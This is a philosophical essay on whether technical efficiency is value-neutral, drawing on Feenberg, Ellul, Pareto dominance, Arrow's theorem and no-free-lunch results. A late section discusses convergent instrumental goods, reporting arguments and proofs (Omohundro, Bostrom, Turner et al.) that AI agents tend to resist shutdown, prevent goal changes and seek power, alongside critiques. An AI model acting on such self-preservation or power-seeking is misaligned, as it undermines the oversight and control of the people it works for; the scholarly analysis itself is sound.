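When there are more workable designs than needed, people have a real choice only if the best designs tie on an agreed measure, or if people have not agreed on a measure. Exact ties must be rare, so whether there is a real choice depends almost entirely on whether people agree. The argument about changing problems is therefore stronger here than the argument about surplus solutions. The Minitel's users, for example, changed what counted as success after the engineers had finished.

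Feenberg anticipates the reply that this is only an early disagreement about goals, after which the engineer decides. He objects that talk of goals leaves out the way of life a device makes possible. This may be a fair complaint about how managers write specifications, but it does not show that the ranking of methods remains undetermined once people have agreed on a specification, however much it includes.

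In *Critical Constructivism*, Feenberg says that engineers and managers generally make technical choices on rational grounds, including efficiency, but that these choices are still biased. On this version of his theory, the engineers may have measured everything correctly. The bias comes from what their employers asked them to measure and from which designs had been developed. A design may become the most efficient because it attracted most of the money and effort. On Feenberg's account, the low-wheeled bicycle received all the later improvements once it had beaten its high-wheeled rival, which therefore looks like a clumsy early stage.

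### Standards that stop counting as costs

Feenberg's account of settled standards is more original. He says that people normally apply the word "efficiency" only to the narrow range of things their economic decisions affect, and leave out whatever is no longer in dispute. Once the United States had a safety code for steamboat boilers, for instance, owners treated a thick wall as part of what a boiler was, not as an added expense for safety, and leaving it out was a crime rather than a saving. Similarly, the household's dryer has a switch that cuts the power if the drum overheats. The switch adds something to the price, but nobody counts fire safety as a separate item alongside electricity and minutes of work.

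Boulding showed that somebody has to decide which outputs are useful, and Feenberg adds that this decision may be so old that nobody remembers making it. A comparison of efficiency can therefore reflect the results of old political arguments, even if the people making it have stated their own end clearly.

Feenberg's next conclusion does not follow. He says that when a government raises a standard, it changes the definition of the object, and that nobody is trading one good for another. But thick boiler walls use iron whether or not accountants list it separately, and the iron has other uses, as the platinum did in Weber's workshop. An economist could still work out what the code cost. Feenberg does concede that new demands can reduce efficiency until engineers find better designs, and that estimates of costs and benefits may help governments set priorities.

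He also predicts that people will one day mock the opponents of clean-air rules as they now mock the factory owners who defended child labour. He may be right about clean air, but as a general rule the prediction depends on standards that turned out well. Governments also adopt standards that stay expensive, and sometimes repeal them.

### When a design escapes a trade-off

Another reason Feenberg plays down the costs is that he thinks a clever mechanism can meet several demands at once. He borrows the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon's term *concretization* for innovations of this kind. One of his examples is the electric car, which he thinks meets the demands of both environmentalists and commuters. In *Critical Theory of Technology* (1991), he says that people who regard technology as a neutral tool have a fundamental law: "You cannot optimize two variables." He thinks this is true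 of exchange, where more of one thing means less of another, but not of good design.

This is awkward for the rest of his theory. Suppose a manufacturer releases a heat-pump dryer that needs the same 5 minutes of work as the old one but uses 1 kilowatt-hour instead of 2. The new dryer dominates the old one, meaning that it is better on one measure and no worse on the other. The household therefore does not have to decide how many minutes a kilowatt-hour is worth. The more often engineers produce such designs, the less people can disagree about which design is more efficient, and the better Ellul's position looks.

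This still isn't enough for Ellul. The new dryer does not dominate the rack, which uses only half a kilowatt-hour. It may not even dominate the old dryer if the household also counts purchase price and running time, since heat-pump dryers usually cost more and take longer. The electric car meets the two demands Feenberg mentions, but a driver who makes long journeys far from any charger may have other demands, and so may somebody who lives beside a lithium mine. Cutting exhaust fumes also became a demand partly because people campaigned for it. Efficiency is thus less relative than Feenberg says in one respect, because a good design can spare people from weighing one end against another, though they still have to decide which ends to count.

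### Kirkpatrick's objections and Feenberg's replies

Kirkpatrick supports most of Feenberg's project but finds the idea of formal bias too narrow. Feenberg holds that prejudiced decisions about technology lead to avoidable inefficiency. Kirkpatrick's counterexample is the Mosquito, a device that property owners in Britain have used to drive away teenagers. It emits an unpleasant sound at a pitch adults can no longer hear. He also cites Cynthia Cockburn's study of nineteenth-century printing, in which unions and managers agreed to keep some machines unnecessarily heavy. Women were not allowed to work with machinery above a certain weight, so the agreement reserved the better-paid work for men.

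The printing machines may fit Feenberg's expectation, since the extra weight presumably wasted metal and effort. The Mosquito does not, because it can do exactly what its buyers want at little cost. The objection is to what the buyers want, so an efficiency audit would find nothing wrong. Rothbard made much the same point about people who want to persecute a minority efficiently.

Kirkpatrick also argues that a technology can harm some people without giving anyone else more control. He mentions the Windows operating system, which put many blind and partially sighted computer users out of work. It is hard to see which managers gained power as a result. In such cases the designers did not consider some people's needs, and operational autonomy does not seem to explain much.

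Another of his objections concerns the modern workplace. He draws on *The New Spirit of Capitalism*, in which Luc Boltanski and Eve Chiapello studied management texts, to argue that firms now expect workers to manage themselves and adopt the firm's aims as their own. Feenberg, who answers his critics without naming them, says that his argument never depended on assembly lines and concerns a broad pattern of development that puts power in the hands of managers. He points to the few large internet companies that have built their services around collecting personal data. Neither writer settles the factual question of how much freedom self-managing workers have. But a salesperson who can decide how to meet a target, with no say in the target itself, has a choice only of means.

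Feenberg's remedy is to let more people take part in technical decisions. Some object that the public lacks the knowledge, and he grants that democratic publics make bad decisions, citing the movement against vaccination as a warning. He also describes the water crisis in Flint, Michigan, where residents noticed the colour and smell of their water and a scientist who helped them found lead in it. The case is good evidence that outsiders can notice harms that officials have left out of account. But a vote can settle whose ends count without showing that those ends are good. The case therefore does not answer Horkheimer, who thought that a democracy without rational standards rests on people's interests, and that economic forces shape those interests.

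### Ends that people fit to their means

Ellul might say that all of this misses his point. Feenberg, in *Questioning Technology*, groups him with thinkers who believe that efficiency overrides every other norm. Ellul could give up the comparison with 3 and 4, grant that every calculation of efficiency needs an end, and still deny that this gives anyone a real choice, on the grounds that people in a technological society take their ends from the means they already have.

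In *The Technological System*, Ellul argues that technology grows out of what is already possible rather than advancing towards goals. On his account, people went into space only because progress in fuels, metals, radio and electronics had made it possible. Somebody can always supply a purpose afterwards, so the efficiency calculation will have the end it logically needs, but that purpose played no part in the decision about what to build.

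In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the American political theorist Langdon Winner described a related process he called *reverse adaptation*, in which people adjust their ends to match the character of the available means. He was thinking especially of large organisations. An organisation with expensive equipment and expert staff may look for a new mission to suit them, put pressure on its regulators, or encourage the public to want what it supplies.

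The same thing could happen in the household. Once it owns a dryer, it may start washing clothes after a single wearing because this is so easy, and in time its members may come to feel that a shirt they have worn once is dirty. They will then sincerely say that they need a dryer. Feenberg uses a similar case, fast food, to explain what worries thinkers like Ellul. If dinner is only a matter of nourishment, a quick meal is more efficient than an hour around the family table. People who start to judge dinner this way have stopped counting the gathering as one of its results, perhaps without deciding that it didn't matter.

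Dewey would regard some changes of this kind as learning, as when the household found it needed only one school uniform. But the household that now washes everything after one wearing may never have compared its new standard of cleanliness with the time and electricity it takes. Reverse adaptation is worrying mainly in cases like this, where people acquire an end without seeing what they have given up for it.

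Ellul concedes the logical point and replies with a factual claim about how people come to want things. Some ends clearly do follow from means. If people would have wanted different things with different tools, then earlier decisions about which tools to build were also decisions about ends, even if nobody saw them that way. But people also make demands that do not suit existing equipment, as environmental campaigners have done with power stations and cars. The Minitel is harder to classify. Its users defied the engineers by turning a database terminal into a way to meet strangers, but many might never have wanted to meet strangers by typing if the telephone company had not offered them a terminal.

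## Formal results: comparing methods on several criteria

Ellul would have a much better case if people could identify the best method without weighing one criterion against another. They would still have to agree on what to count, but nobody would need to say how many minutes of work a kilowatt-hour is worth. Economists and mathematicians have worked out fairly exactly how far we can get without such weighing.

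Suppose a cannery can fillet the same load of fish by any of three methods. The figures are invented, and "injuries" means cuts bad enough for someone to record.

| Method | Hours of labour | Electricity (kWh) | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1,000 | 2 |
| B | 20 | 200 | 3 |
| C | 22 | 250 | 1 |

### Dominance

One method dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The heat-pump dryer dominated the old one in this sense. If the cannery counts only labour and electricity, B dominates C, because it uses 2 fewer hours of labour and 50 kWh less electricity. The manager can reject C without knowing the prices of labour and electricity, because B is cheaper as long as both cost something.

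Neither A nor B dominates the other. A saves 10 hours but uses 800 kWh more, so it is cheaper than B only if an hour costs more than 80 kWh.

The Pareto frontier, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, is the set of options that no other option dominates. *A phase transition for the probability of being a maximum* (2021) calls it the Pareto front.

A method on the frontier need not be better than every method off it. If labour costs £15 an hour and electricity 30p per kWh, A costs £450, B £360 and C £405. A is on the frontier and C isn't, yet C is cheaper than A. The manager has a reason to reject C only while B is available, because without B, C would be the cheapest method.

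### Koopmans's definition of efficiency

In *Efficient Allocation of Resources*, the economist Tjalling Koopmans (1951) uses dominance to define efficient production without mentioning prices. He treats production as a collection of activities, each of which turns fixed amounts of some goods into fixed amounts of others, and he writes outputs as positive numbers and inputs as negative ones. A plan is efficient if no other attainable plan has every number at least as large and at least one larger. He wanted a definition that would also work where no market supplies prices, as when the US Air Force plans its supplies or a railway decides where to send empty wagons.

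Koopmans then shows that every efficient plan has a set of prices at which no activity makes a profit and every activity in use breaks even. Conversely, any attainable plan with such prices is efficient. If the cannery ignores injuries and uses only method B, an hour can have any price up to 80 kWh. If it uses only A, the price must be at least 80 kWh, and if it uses both, the price must be exactly 80 kWh.

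The engineering alone doesn't supply the weights, because different efficient plans have different prices, and the manager can read off the prices only after choosing a plan. Koopmans says that a central authority might set the prices of final goods, or that they might come from a market, in which case they reflect what consumers want, weighted by how income is distributed. He calls these "steering prices" because changing them can move production from one efficient plan to another.

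He does mention in a footnote that a few activities may be technically superior to all others whatever combination of goods people want. Ellul would then be right about which activities to use, provided everyone agreed on which goods and resources to count.

Koopmans also lets the manager combine activities, which rules out more methods. Suppose method D takes 16 hours and 700 kWh. Neither A nor B dominates it, but filleting half the fish by A and half by B would take 15 hours and 600 kWh, so D is not the cheapest at any prices. Ruling out D depends on his assumption that an activity can run at any scale. If the cannery has room for only one production line, and has at most 17 hours of labour and 750 kWh available, D is the only one of the four methods it can use.

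### Scoring each method by its own best weights

Dominance can show that C is worse than B, but not by how much. In 1957 the Cambridge economist Michael Farrell proposed a score. Førsund and Sarafoglou (2003), in *The Tale of Two Research Communities*, describe his three measures:

- *Technical efficiency* is the amount of input that best practice would need for the same output, divided by the amount actually used, with the inputs kept in the same proportions. Some mixture of A and B can do C's work with 90 per cent of C's labour and 90 per cent of its electricity, so C scores 0.90.
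- *Price efficiency* is the lowest possible cost of the output, divided by what it would cost to produce it with the existing proportions of inputs and no technical waste.
- *Overall efficiency* is the product of the other two, and equals the lowest possible cost divided by the actual cost.

Method A has a technical efficiency of 1. At £15 an hour and 30p per kWh, however, A costs £450 and B costs £360, so A's overall efficiency is 360/450, or 0.80. If wages double, A costs £600 and B costs £660. A's overall efficiency rises to 1 and B's falls from 1 to 0.91, although each method uses the same amount of labour and electricity as before.

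Farrell recommended comparing producers with the best practice anyone had observed, and applied this to American farming, state by state. A score of 1 therefore means that nobody in the comparison did better, although a better result may be possible. Ellul's automatism has the same limit, since he refers to the most efficient method among those used so far or now proposed.

Public services often produce several outputs that have no prices. Charnes, Cooper and Rhodes (1978), in *Measuring the efficiency of decision making units*, discuss Follow Through, a US federal education programme. They suggest judging its schools by arithmetic scores, by tests of pupils' attitudes, and by how well pupils control their bodies, for example when treading water. The inputs might include teachers' hours and the time parents give.

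Their technique, data envelopment analysis, divides a school's weighted outputs by its weighted inputs. The analyst chooses weights separately for each school to make its ratio as high as possible, provided that no school would score more than 1 with those weights. DEAzone, a website about the technique, explains that this allows for the possibility that different units, such as schools, legitimately value inputs and outputs differently.

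If we apply this to method C, counting only labour and electricity, its most favourable weighting makes an hour of labour worth 80 kWh. A and B then each use the equivalent of 1,800 kWh and C uses 2,010, so C scores 0.90, as it did on Farrell's measure. Any other weighting would give C a lower score, so its supporters can't complain that the analyst chose the wrong weights.

They can complain that the analyst left out injuries. If injuries count, C scores 1 when all its weight is placed on them. A also scores 1 when all its weight is on labour, and B when all its weight is on electricity, so all three methods are rated fully efficient. A school with the best swimming results per teacher-hour would also be rated fully efficient, however badly its pupils did at arithmetic.

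Charnes and colleagues describe the weights as "objectively determined". This is true in that a computer calculates them from the data, so nobody has to supply them. But the weights differ from school to school, and somebody had to decide to count treading water as an output.

### How quickly dominance runs out

When the cannery added a third criterion, its only case of dominance disappeared. Adding criteria typically makes dominance rarer. If two methods have unrelated scores, the chance that one dominates the other is 1/2 on two criteria and 1/16 on five.

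Bentley, Kung and colleagues (1998), in *On the Average Number of Maxima in a set of Vectors*, derive a recurrence for larger numbers of options. They assume that every way of ordering the options on each criterion is equally likely. If *M*(*n*, *d*) is the average number of undominated options among *n* options on *d* criteria, we can write

$$M(n,1)=1, \qquad M(n,d)=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{M(k,d-1)}{k}.$$

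The formula follows from ranking the options from best to worst on one criterion. Only the *k* − 1 options ranked above the option in place *k* can dominate it, and one of them does so only if it also beats that option on all the remaining criteria. Among any *k* options, an average of *M*(*k*, *d* − 1) are undominated on those remaining criteria, so each has a chance of *M*(*k*, *d* − 1)/*k* of being undominated. Adding these chances for all *n* places gives the formula. For 100 options and two criteria, the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 5.

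| Criteria | Undominated out of 100 | Undominated out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | 14 | 49 |
| 4 | 28 | 165 |
| 5 | 44 | 426 |

With ten criteria, about 94 of the 100 options are undominated.

Dominance is very useful when there are few criteria. With two criteria, an engineer can discard about 95 of 100 designs without weighing one criterion against the other. With five criteria and 10,000 designs, the engineer can still discard about 96 per cent, but more than 400 designs remain, and dominance gives no reason to choose any one of them over another.

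Real scores are usually related. If methods that save labour also tend to save electricity, fewer methods are undominated, and if the two criteria rank everything in the same order, only one is. If methods that save labour tend to use more electricity, more are undominated. When all 100 options lie on a straight line along which every gain on one criterion means a loss on the other, no option dominates another. If the options are instead spread evenly over the triangle beneath such a line, the correlation between the criteria is −0.5 and about 17 of the 100 are undominated, compared with about 5 when the criteria are unrelated. Baryshnikov's *On expected number of maximal points in polytopes* studies how quickly the number of undominated options can grow for regions of different shapes.

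Scores on different criteria probably tend to be negatively correlated across the options on a real shortlist, because firms will already have dropped most of the methods that are worse on every criterion. New designs of the kind Feenberg admires, which meet several demands at once, have the opposite effect, since each may dominate several older methods.

### Letting the criteria vote

The manager might try to choose between A, B and C by majority vote, with each criterion counting as one vote. From best to worst, the methods rank A, B, C on labour; B, C, A on electricity; and C, A, B on injuries. A beats B on two of the three criteria, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so each method loses to another. If the manager compares A with B first and then compares the winner with C, C wins. If she starts with B and C and then compares the winner with A, A wins.

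She could instead give two points for first place, one for second and none for third, but each method would then get three points. Now suppose a salesman offers method E, which takes 21 hours, uses 240 kWh and causes 4 injuries. B is better in every respect, so nobody would choose E. But if the manager ranks all four methods and gives three points for first place, two for second, one for third and none for fourth, B gets 6 points, A 5, C 4 and E 3. Adding E has broken the tie in B's favour.

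In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that difficulties like these are unavoidable when a society combines its members' rankings into one. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, applies the proof to scientists who compare theories by such criteria as simplicity and accuracy. For production methods, Arrow's conditions would be as follows:

- The rule produces an overall ranking, however the individual criteria rank the methods.
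- If one method is better than another on every criterion, the rule ranks it higher.
- The overall ranking of two methods depends only on how the criteria rank those two.
- No single criterion always prevails over the rest.

Arrow's theorem implies that if there are at least three methods, no rule that uses only the rankings can meet all four conditions. Majority voting fails because it can produce a circle instead of a ranking, and the points system fails the third condition. The manager could decide by injuries and use the other criteria only to break ties. This meets every condition except the last, but the cannery would have to accept any amount of extra labour to prevent a single cut. Okasha considers a similar rule, under which scientists always prefer the theory that fits the data better. He rejects it partly because real data contain random errors, which a theory can fit too closely.

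Philosophers and engineers disagree about whether the theorem applies to engineering design. Some think it applies in full, because combining criteria has the same structure as combining votes. *Arrow's Theorem and Engineering Design Decision Making* (1999) argues that it applies only indirectly. The manager has reason to accept the last condition because she wants all three criteria to matter, even though overruling a criterion such as electricity would not wrong it in the way a dictator wrongs citizens.

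Michael Morreau objects to the first condition. He argues that a rule for choosing theories need not deal with every possible set of rankings, because some could never arise. For example, a theory could not have been less simple than it is. The manager might similarly say that she needs a rule only for her three methods, with the figures they have. Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, replies to Morreau and also reports an argument by Kolm about choices made by societies. Kolm held that to justify a choice by people's preferences, we must consider what we would have chosen if those preferences had been different. This seems right for the cannery too. If the manager says she chose B because of the figures, she should be able to say whether she would still have chosen it if it had caused thirty injuries.

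### Comparable scales bring back the weights

Arrow's theorem assumes that the rule uses only rankings, but the manager also knows that B takes twice as much labour as A and that A takes five times as much electricity as B. The economist Amartya Sen showed that using richer information of this kind can avoid Arrow's impossibility result, and Okasha applies Sen's idea to the choice of theories.

The criteria don't need to share a unit. Hours, kilowatt-hours and injuries each have a natural zero, so the manager can compare percentage changes across them. Okasha points out that separate scales with natural zeros are enough to avoid Arrow's result if they have no negative values.

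For example, the manager could multiply the three figures for each method and choose the method with the smallest product. The products are 20,000 for A, 12,000 for B and 5,500 for C, so she would choose C. If she measured electricity in joules, all three products would grow by the same factor, so the ranking would not change. She seems to have found the best method without putting a price on anything.

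But the rule does contain weights, because it treats a 1 per cent cut in labour as worth the same as a 1 per cent cut in injuries. If the manager cares more about labour, she can cube the hours before multiplying, and A wins. If she cares less about injuries, she can use the fourth root of their number, and B wins. All these rules meet Arrow's conditions, and none depends on the choice of units. (They share one peculiarity, which is that a method with no injuries would score zero and win however much labour it took.)

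Okasha reaches a similar conclusion about science. Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, had argued that scientists share their criteria but can reasonably weight them differently, so there are many acceptable rules for choosing a theory. Arrow's theorem seems to imply that there are none. Richer information avoids the theorem, but Okasha says we are then left with Kuhn's problem of too many acceptable rules.

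There are exceptions when the criteria all matter for the sake of one further end, because that end determines the weights. Bayesians, who think of belief in terms of probability, multiply a theory's probability before the evidence by the probability of the evidence if the theory is true. They have arguments for this rule because both numbers help to answer how far to believe the theory. Likewise, a firm that cares only about profit can convert hours and kilowatt-hours into pounds.

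*Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* proposes grading theories on every criterion in the same vocabulary. Boyer-Kassem (2026) returns to the debate in *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading*. Grades require less precision than prices, but if the manager calls 22 hours "acceptable" and two injuries "poor", she has already compared labour with injuries.

### Whether dominance involves a value judgement

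Charnes and colleagues say their test of efficiency assumes that using less of any input, or producing more of any output, "has some value". The test therefore depends on an assumption about value, though a very weak one, because nobody has to say how much these improvements are worth.

Economists have long argued about whether the Pareto principle is a value judgement. In their usual version, the criteria are people's preferences, and a change is an improvement if somebody prefers it and nobody objects. Some hold that an economist who identifies such a change is only reporting facts about preferences. Others reply that calling the change an improvement recommends it, and that this recommendation rests on the ethical view that people's preferences ought to count even when they are spiteful or badly informed. A view can be a value judgement even if nearly everyone accepts it.

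Each side is right about a different statement. The four figures for labour and electricity establish that B dominates C on those two criteria. Concluding that the cannery should therefore not use C also requires assuming that labour and electricity are costs and that nothing else matters.

Using less labour isn't always better. Suppose a town runs the cannery mainly to give people work, so that more hours are better. On labour and electricity, B and C now both dominate A, because they provide more work and use less power. B no longer dominates C, because C provides two more hours. A is therefore no longer on the frontier and C now is, though the figures in the table haven't changed. Koopmans deals with this in another footnote, where he treats leisure as something people produce with the labour they don't use elsewhere. That suits workers who prefer leisure, but it doesn't cover those who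 would rather work.

### Who writes the list

Koopmans defines final goods as those that people desire for consumption or for delivery outside the part of the economy under study. He says that the classification may differ from one application to another, so someone has to make it each time. In the cannery, C is ruled out if the list of final goods omits injuries, but not if it includes them. Whoever writes the list can therefore decide, without setting any weights, whether C is ruled out.

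A single criterion can also involve weighting. The injuries column counts every injury equally, so three nicks from a knife count for more than a lost finger. The manager could split the column into minor and serious injuries, but she would then have four criteria and fewer cases of dominance. Okasha makes the same point about simplicity in science. According to Kuhn, Copernicus's astronomy was mathematically simpler than Ptolemy's but took just as much work to calculate with. Splitting simplicity into two criteria removes the ambiguity but gives scientists one more criterion to weigh.

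Merging criteria has the opposite effect. If the manager merges them all into one number, one method will always be best, unless there is a tie. Someone can therefore get a clear verdict by shortening the list of criteria, or keep a favourite method from being ruled out by adding a criterion on which it comes first.

### Rough agreement about weights

Once people agree on the list of criteria, and on whether more or less of each is better, they can all reject the dominated methods, whatever positive weights each person prefers. A manager and a trade union might disagree about what an hour of work is worth and still agree to reject method E.

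They can often go further without agreeing on exact weights. At £15 an hour and 30p per kWh, C is cheaper than A and causes fewer injuries. It costs £45 more than B but causes two fewer injuries, so it is better if preventing an injury is worth more than £22.50. An accountant who values this at £100 and a union official who values it at £5,000 will both choose C, and may never find out that they disagree. They agree on C only because both values are well above £22.50, though they might well feel that the choice followed from the figures alone, much as Ellul describes. A manager who valued preventing an injury at £10, because the firm bears the expense of a bandage but not the worker's pain, would choose B.

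## Formal results: measures meant to serve any end

The cannery's manager could leave her weights vague, but she still had to know that the cannery's purpose was to fillet fish. Someone without even that knowledge could compare methods by how much they yield of the things nearly every end requires. A household could probably use another half-hour and another £20 whether it wants dry clothes, a hot dinner or a quiet evening. If this holds in general, a method that leaves people with more time, money or energy is better whatever they want, and Ellul's most efficient method would be determinate without anybody choosing an end.

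### Primary goods

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the political philosopher John Rawls needed such a measure to compare how people fare under different social arrangements without ranking their ways of life. He proposed comparing their shares of *primary goods*, which he thought any rational person would want whatever else they wanted. He listed rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social conditions for self-respect. Losing their liberty, for example, would make it hard for both a monk and a racing driver to lead the very different lives they want.

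The philosopher Adina Schwartz objected in 1973 that the list favours some ways of life over others. She imagined a socialist who thinks a good life consists of fulfilling work, and that more than modest wealth would get in the way. Rawls had already pointed out that nobody has to accept more wealth than they want. This answers the case of the monk, who can give away a legacy, but it doesn't help someone who wants to live among people who care little about money, because they can't bring that about by turning down their own share.

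The economist Amartya Sen argued in a 1979 lecture, *Equality of What?*, that the same goods serve different people unequally. Someone who uses a wheelchair may have to spend much of their income on getting around, which most people do for almost nothing. So even if we know how much money a method yields, we can't tell how far it advances anyone's ends until we know who gets the money.

Rawls also had to combine the goods into one index. He simplified the task by putting basic liberties first and then considering only the worst-off group, asking which combination of goods a representative member would rationally prefer. He admitted that this relied on intuition. In later work he described primary goods as what people need as free and equal citizens, rather than what everyone happens to want. That may be a good basis for a theory of justice, but it defines the goods by a particular end.

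### Convergent instrumental goods

Writers on artificial intelligence arrived at a similar list while trying to predict how machines with unknown goals would behave. Stephen Omohundro (2008) and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine would probably try to survive, stop anyone from changing its goals, improve its own abilities and acquire resources, since these help with almost any goal. A *convergent instrumental good* is a resource or position, such as energy, money or open options, that helps with most ends. Later writers often group these goods as forms of power, meaning the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes.

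In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues proved a version of the claim about options. To see how the proof works, suppose a town with spare money can either build a swimming pool or pay into a fund that will later build a library or a clinic. An adviser who knows nothing about what the residents want might treat the value of each building as an independent draw from the same distribution. Each building is then equally likely to be the most valuable, so the fund is the better choice with probability two-thirds.

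The result doesn't depend on random draws. We can take any three different values, such as 9, 5 and 1, and assign them to the buildings in every possible way:

| Pool | Library | Clinic | Better move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 1 | Pool |
| 9 | 1 | 5 | Pool |
| 5 | 9 | 1 | Fund |
| 5 | 1 | 9 | Fund |
| 1 | 9 | 5 | Fund |
| 1 | 5 | 9 | Fund |

The fund is better in four of the six rows. When Turner and colleagues write that a move tends to be best for "most" reward functions, they are counting rows in this way. (A reward function assigns a value to every situation an agent could be in.) Their general result is that, for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the move with more options as favour the move with fewer. It holds under these conditions:

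- There are finitely many situations, the agent always knows which one it is in, and what happens next depends only on that situation and on what the agent does.
- The agent makes the best possible choices for its reward function.
- The larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller set, so that relabelling some situations would turn the smaller set into part of the larger one. The agent also has no other route to either set.
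- Every rearrangement of the values counts equally.

Such models usually represent shutdown as a single situation that leads nowhere else, so avoiding it is better under most rearrangements. Turner and colleagues also conjecture, but do not prove, that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They acknowledge that agents in many real tasks cannot see everything relevant, and that real agents rarely make the best possible choices.

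They also define a numerical measure of power:

$$\mathrm{POWER}_{D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim D}\left[V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

Here *s* is the agent's present situation, *R* is a reward function, and *D* is a probability distribution over reward functions. *V*\* is the most reward the agent could collect from *s* onwards, if each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by *γ*, a number between 0 and 1. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent is already in *s* and cannot change that, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average. If *D* draws each reward uniformly from between 0 and 1, a town committed to the pool has a power of 1/2. A town whose fund could still build either a library or a clinic has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

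The move that gives the most power isn't always the best one. Suppose a traveller wants to settle in whichever of three towns suits her best. She can go to Northtown, which has a road on to Easttown, or straight to Easttown, which has a road on to Southtown. Going to Northtown keeps all three towns open and going to Easttown keeps only two, so with values drawn as before, Northtown gives her more power (3/4 against 2/3). But going to Northtown is a detour unless it is her favourite, so it is the right move only one time in three. Turner and colleagues use a case with these figures to show that seeking power is not best by definition.

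### Search methods that do equally well on average

Another theorem seems to point the other way. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, studied search methods, which look for a good solution by trying candidates one at a time. They proved that all such methods do equally well if we average over every possible problem and count each problem equally. For any two methods *a*₁ and *a*₂,

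$$\sum_{f}P(d_m\mid f,m,a_1)=\sum_{f}P(d_m\mid f,m,a_2)$$

where *f* is an objective function, which gives the value of every candidate, and *d*ₘ is the list of values a method has found after *m* different tries. One consequence is that somebody looking for the highest point on a landscape does no better on average by moving uphill than by moving downhill.

Sroka (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization*, works through a case small enough to check by hand, with four places to look that each hold a 0 or a 1. This is like an inspector searching for a leak among four valves. Each valve either leaks or doesn't, which gives 16 possible patterns, and the inspector can check the valves in 24 orders. Whatever the order, the first valve checked leaks in 8 of the patterns. The first leak is at the second valve checked in 4 patterns, at the third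 in 2 and at the fourth in 1. In the remaining pattern nothing leaks. Changing the order partway through doesn't help, because if the first valve is sound, 8 patterns remain, and each of the other valves leaks in half of them.

The theorem requires finitely many candidates and finitely many possible values. Wolpert and Macready count only tries of new candidates, not running time. A method that takes a week per try therefore ranks equal to one that takes a second, so even this general comparison depends on a choice of which resources to count.

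An inspector who knows that one end of the street has older pipes should start there. Igel and Toussaint report in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that such advantages disappear, and all methods do equally well on a set of problems, if and only if the problems are equally likely and the set is *closed under permutation*, which means that rearranging the values of any problem in the set gives a problem that is also in the set. For instance, if it is possible that only valve 1 leaks, it must be just as likely that only valve 2 leaks.

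Very few sets of problems are closed in this way. For the four valves, only 31 of the 65,535 possible sets of patterns are closed. Neighbouring valves usually have similar ages and faults, which is a better reason than this count to think that practical problems lie outside the closed sets. The count alone does not show this, because it treats all sets equally. When Sroka made new test sets by adding and subtracting the original functions, some search orders did consistently better than others.

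*From Performance to Understanding* (2025) concludes that the idea of a best search method for all possible problems is meaningless, though a method can be best for a restricted class. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) argues that a procedure for picking the right method for each problem would not avoid the choice of a class, because, like any other method, it would need assumptions about which problems it will meet. This argument extends the theorem's lesson beyond what Wolpert and Macready proved, but it seems right for any such procedure that has to do better than chance.

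### Why the two theorems are compatible

The two results are compatible, and their small cases share an assumption. Averaging equally over all objective functions amounts to drawing each candidate's value independently from the same distribution, as the town's adviser did with the three buildings.

Imagine three sealed envelopes that contain different sums of money and look exactly alike. It makes no difference which one a player opens first. But a player who may open two and keep the larger sum is better off than a player who may open only one. Wolpert and Macready compare different orders of opening after the same number of envelopes, and any order is a rearrangement of any other. Turner and colleagues compare having more envelopes to choose from with having fewer. (Their agent also knows what is in each envelope before choosing.)

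So if we know nothing about the end, having more time and money to search with is still useful, but we have no reason to prefer one way of searching to another. This gives little support to Ellul's claim, which was about methods.

### What power costs

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow distinguishes between what would be useful to have and what it is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, he writes, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. How much an agent gives up for power depends on what else it wants, just as the cost of Weber's platinum depended on its other uses. If the end is to deliver a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources only delays the delivery. More options also take longer to consider, and other people may resent whoever has them.

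Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that agents have several ends at once. He has plenty of uses for money, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and the welfare of others. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that these arguments also need an account of what counts as promoting a goal. An extra £20 brings somebody closer to affording a £300,000 house but may not make them more likely to buy one.

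Gallow then asks what an agent would probably do if we drew its desires at random. In a single choice between two acts, it is equally likely to prefer either, much as Wolpert and Macready found for search methods. This changes when one act leads to further choices. An agent that can take today's prize or wait to see tomorrow's will probably wait, since it would take today's prize only if it preferred that prize to all the later ones.

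This bias towards having more choices can lead an agent to take more risks, however. Gallow imagines an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which gives it the same choice again if it survives. With random desires, the agent is more likely to play, because playing leads to more choices. Survival and open options are both on the usual lists of convergent goods, but in this game the agent has to risk its survival to keep its options open.

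Gallow also finds that in many simple cases an agent with random desires will tend to keep those desires. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, so even this item on the list is disputed.

### Counting ends depends on how we divide them

Suppose the town could tile its pool in blue, green or white. An adviser who counts these as three pools, alongside a library and a clinic, and treats the five values as independent will find that the pool is the better move three times in five. With only one pool on the list and everything else the same, the fund was better two times in three.

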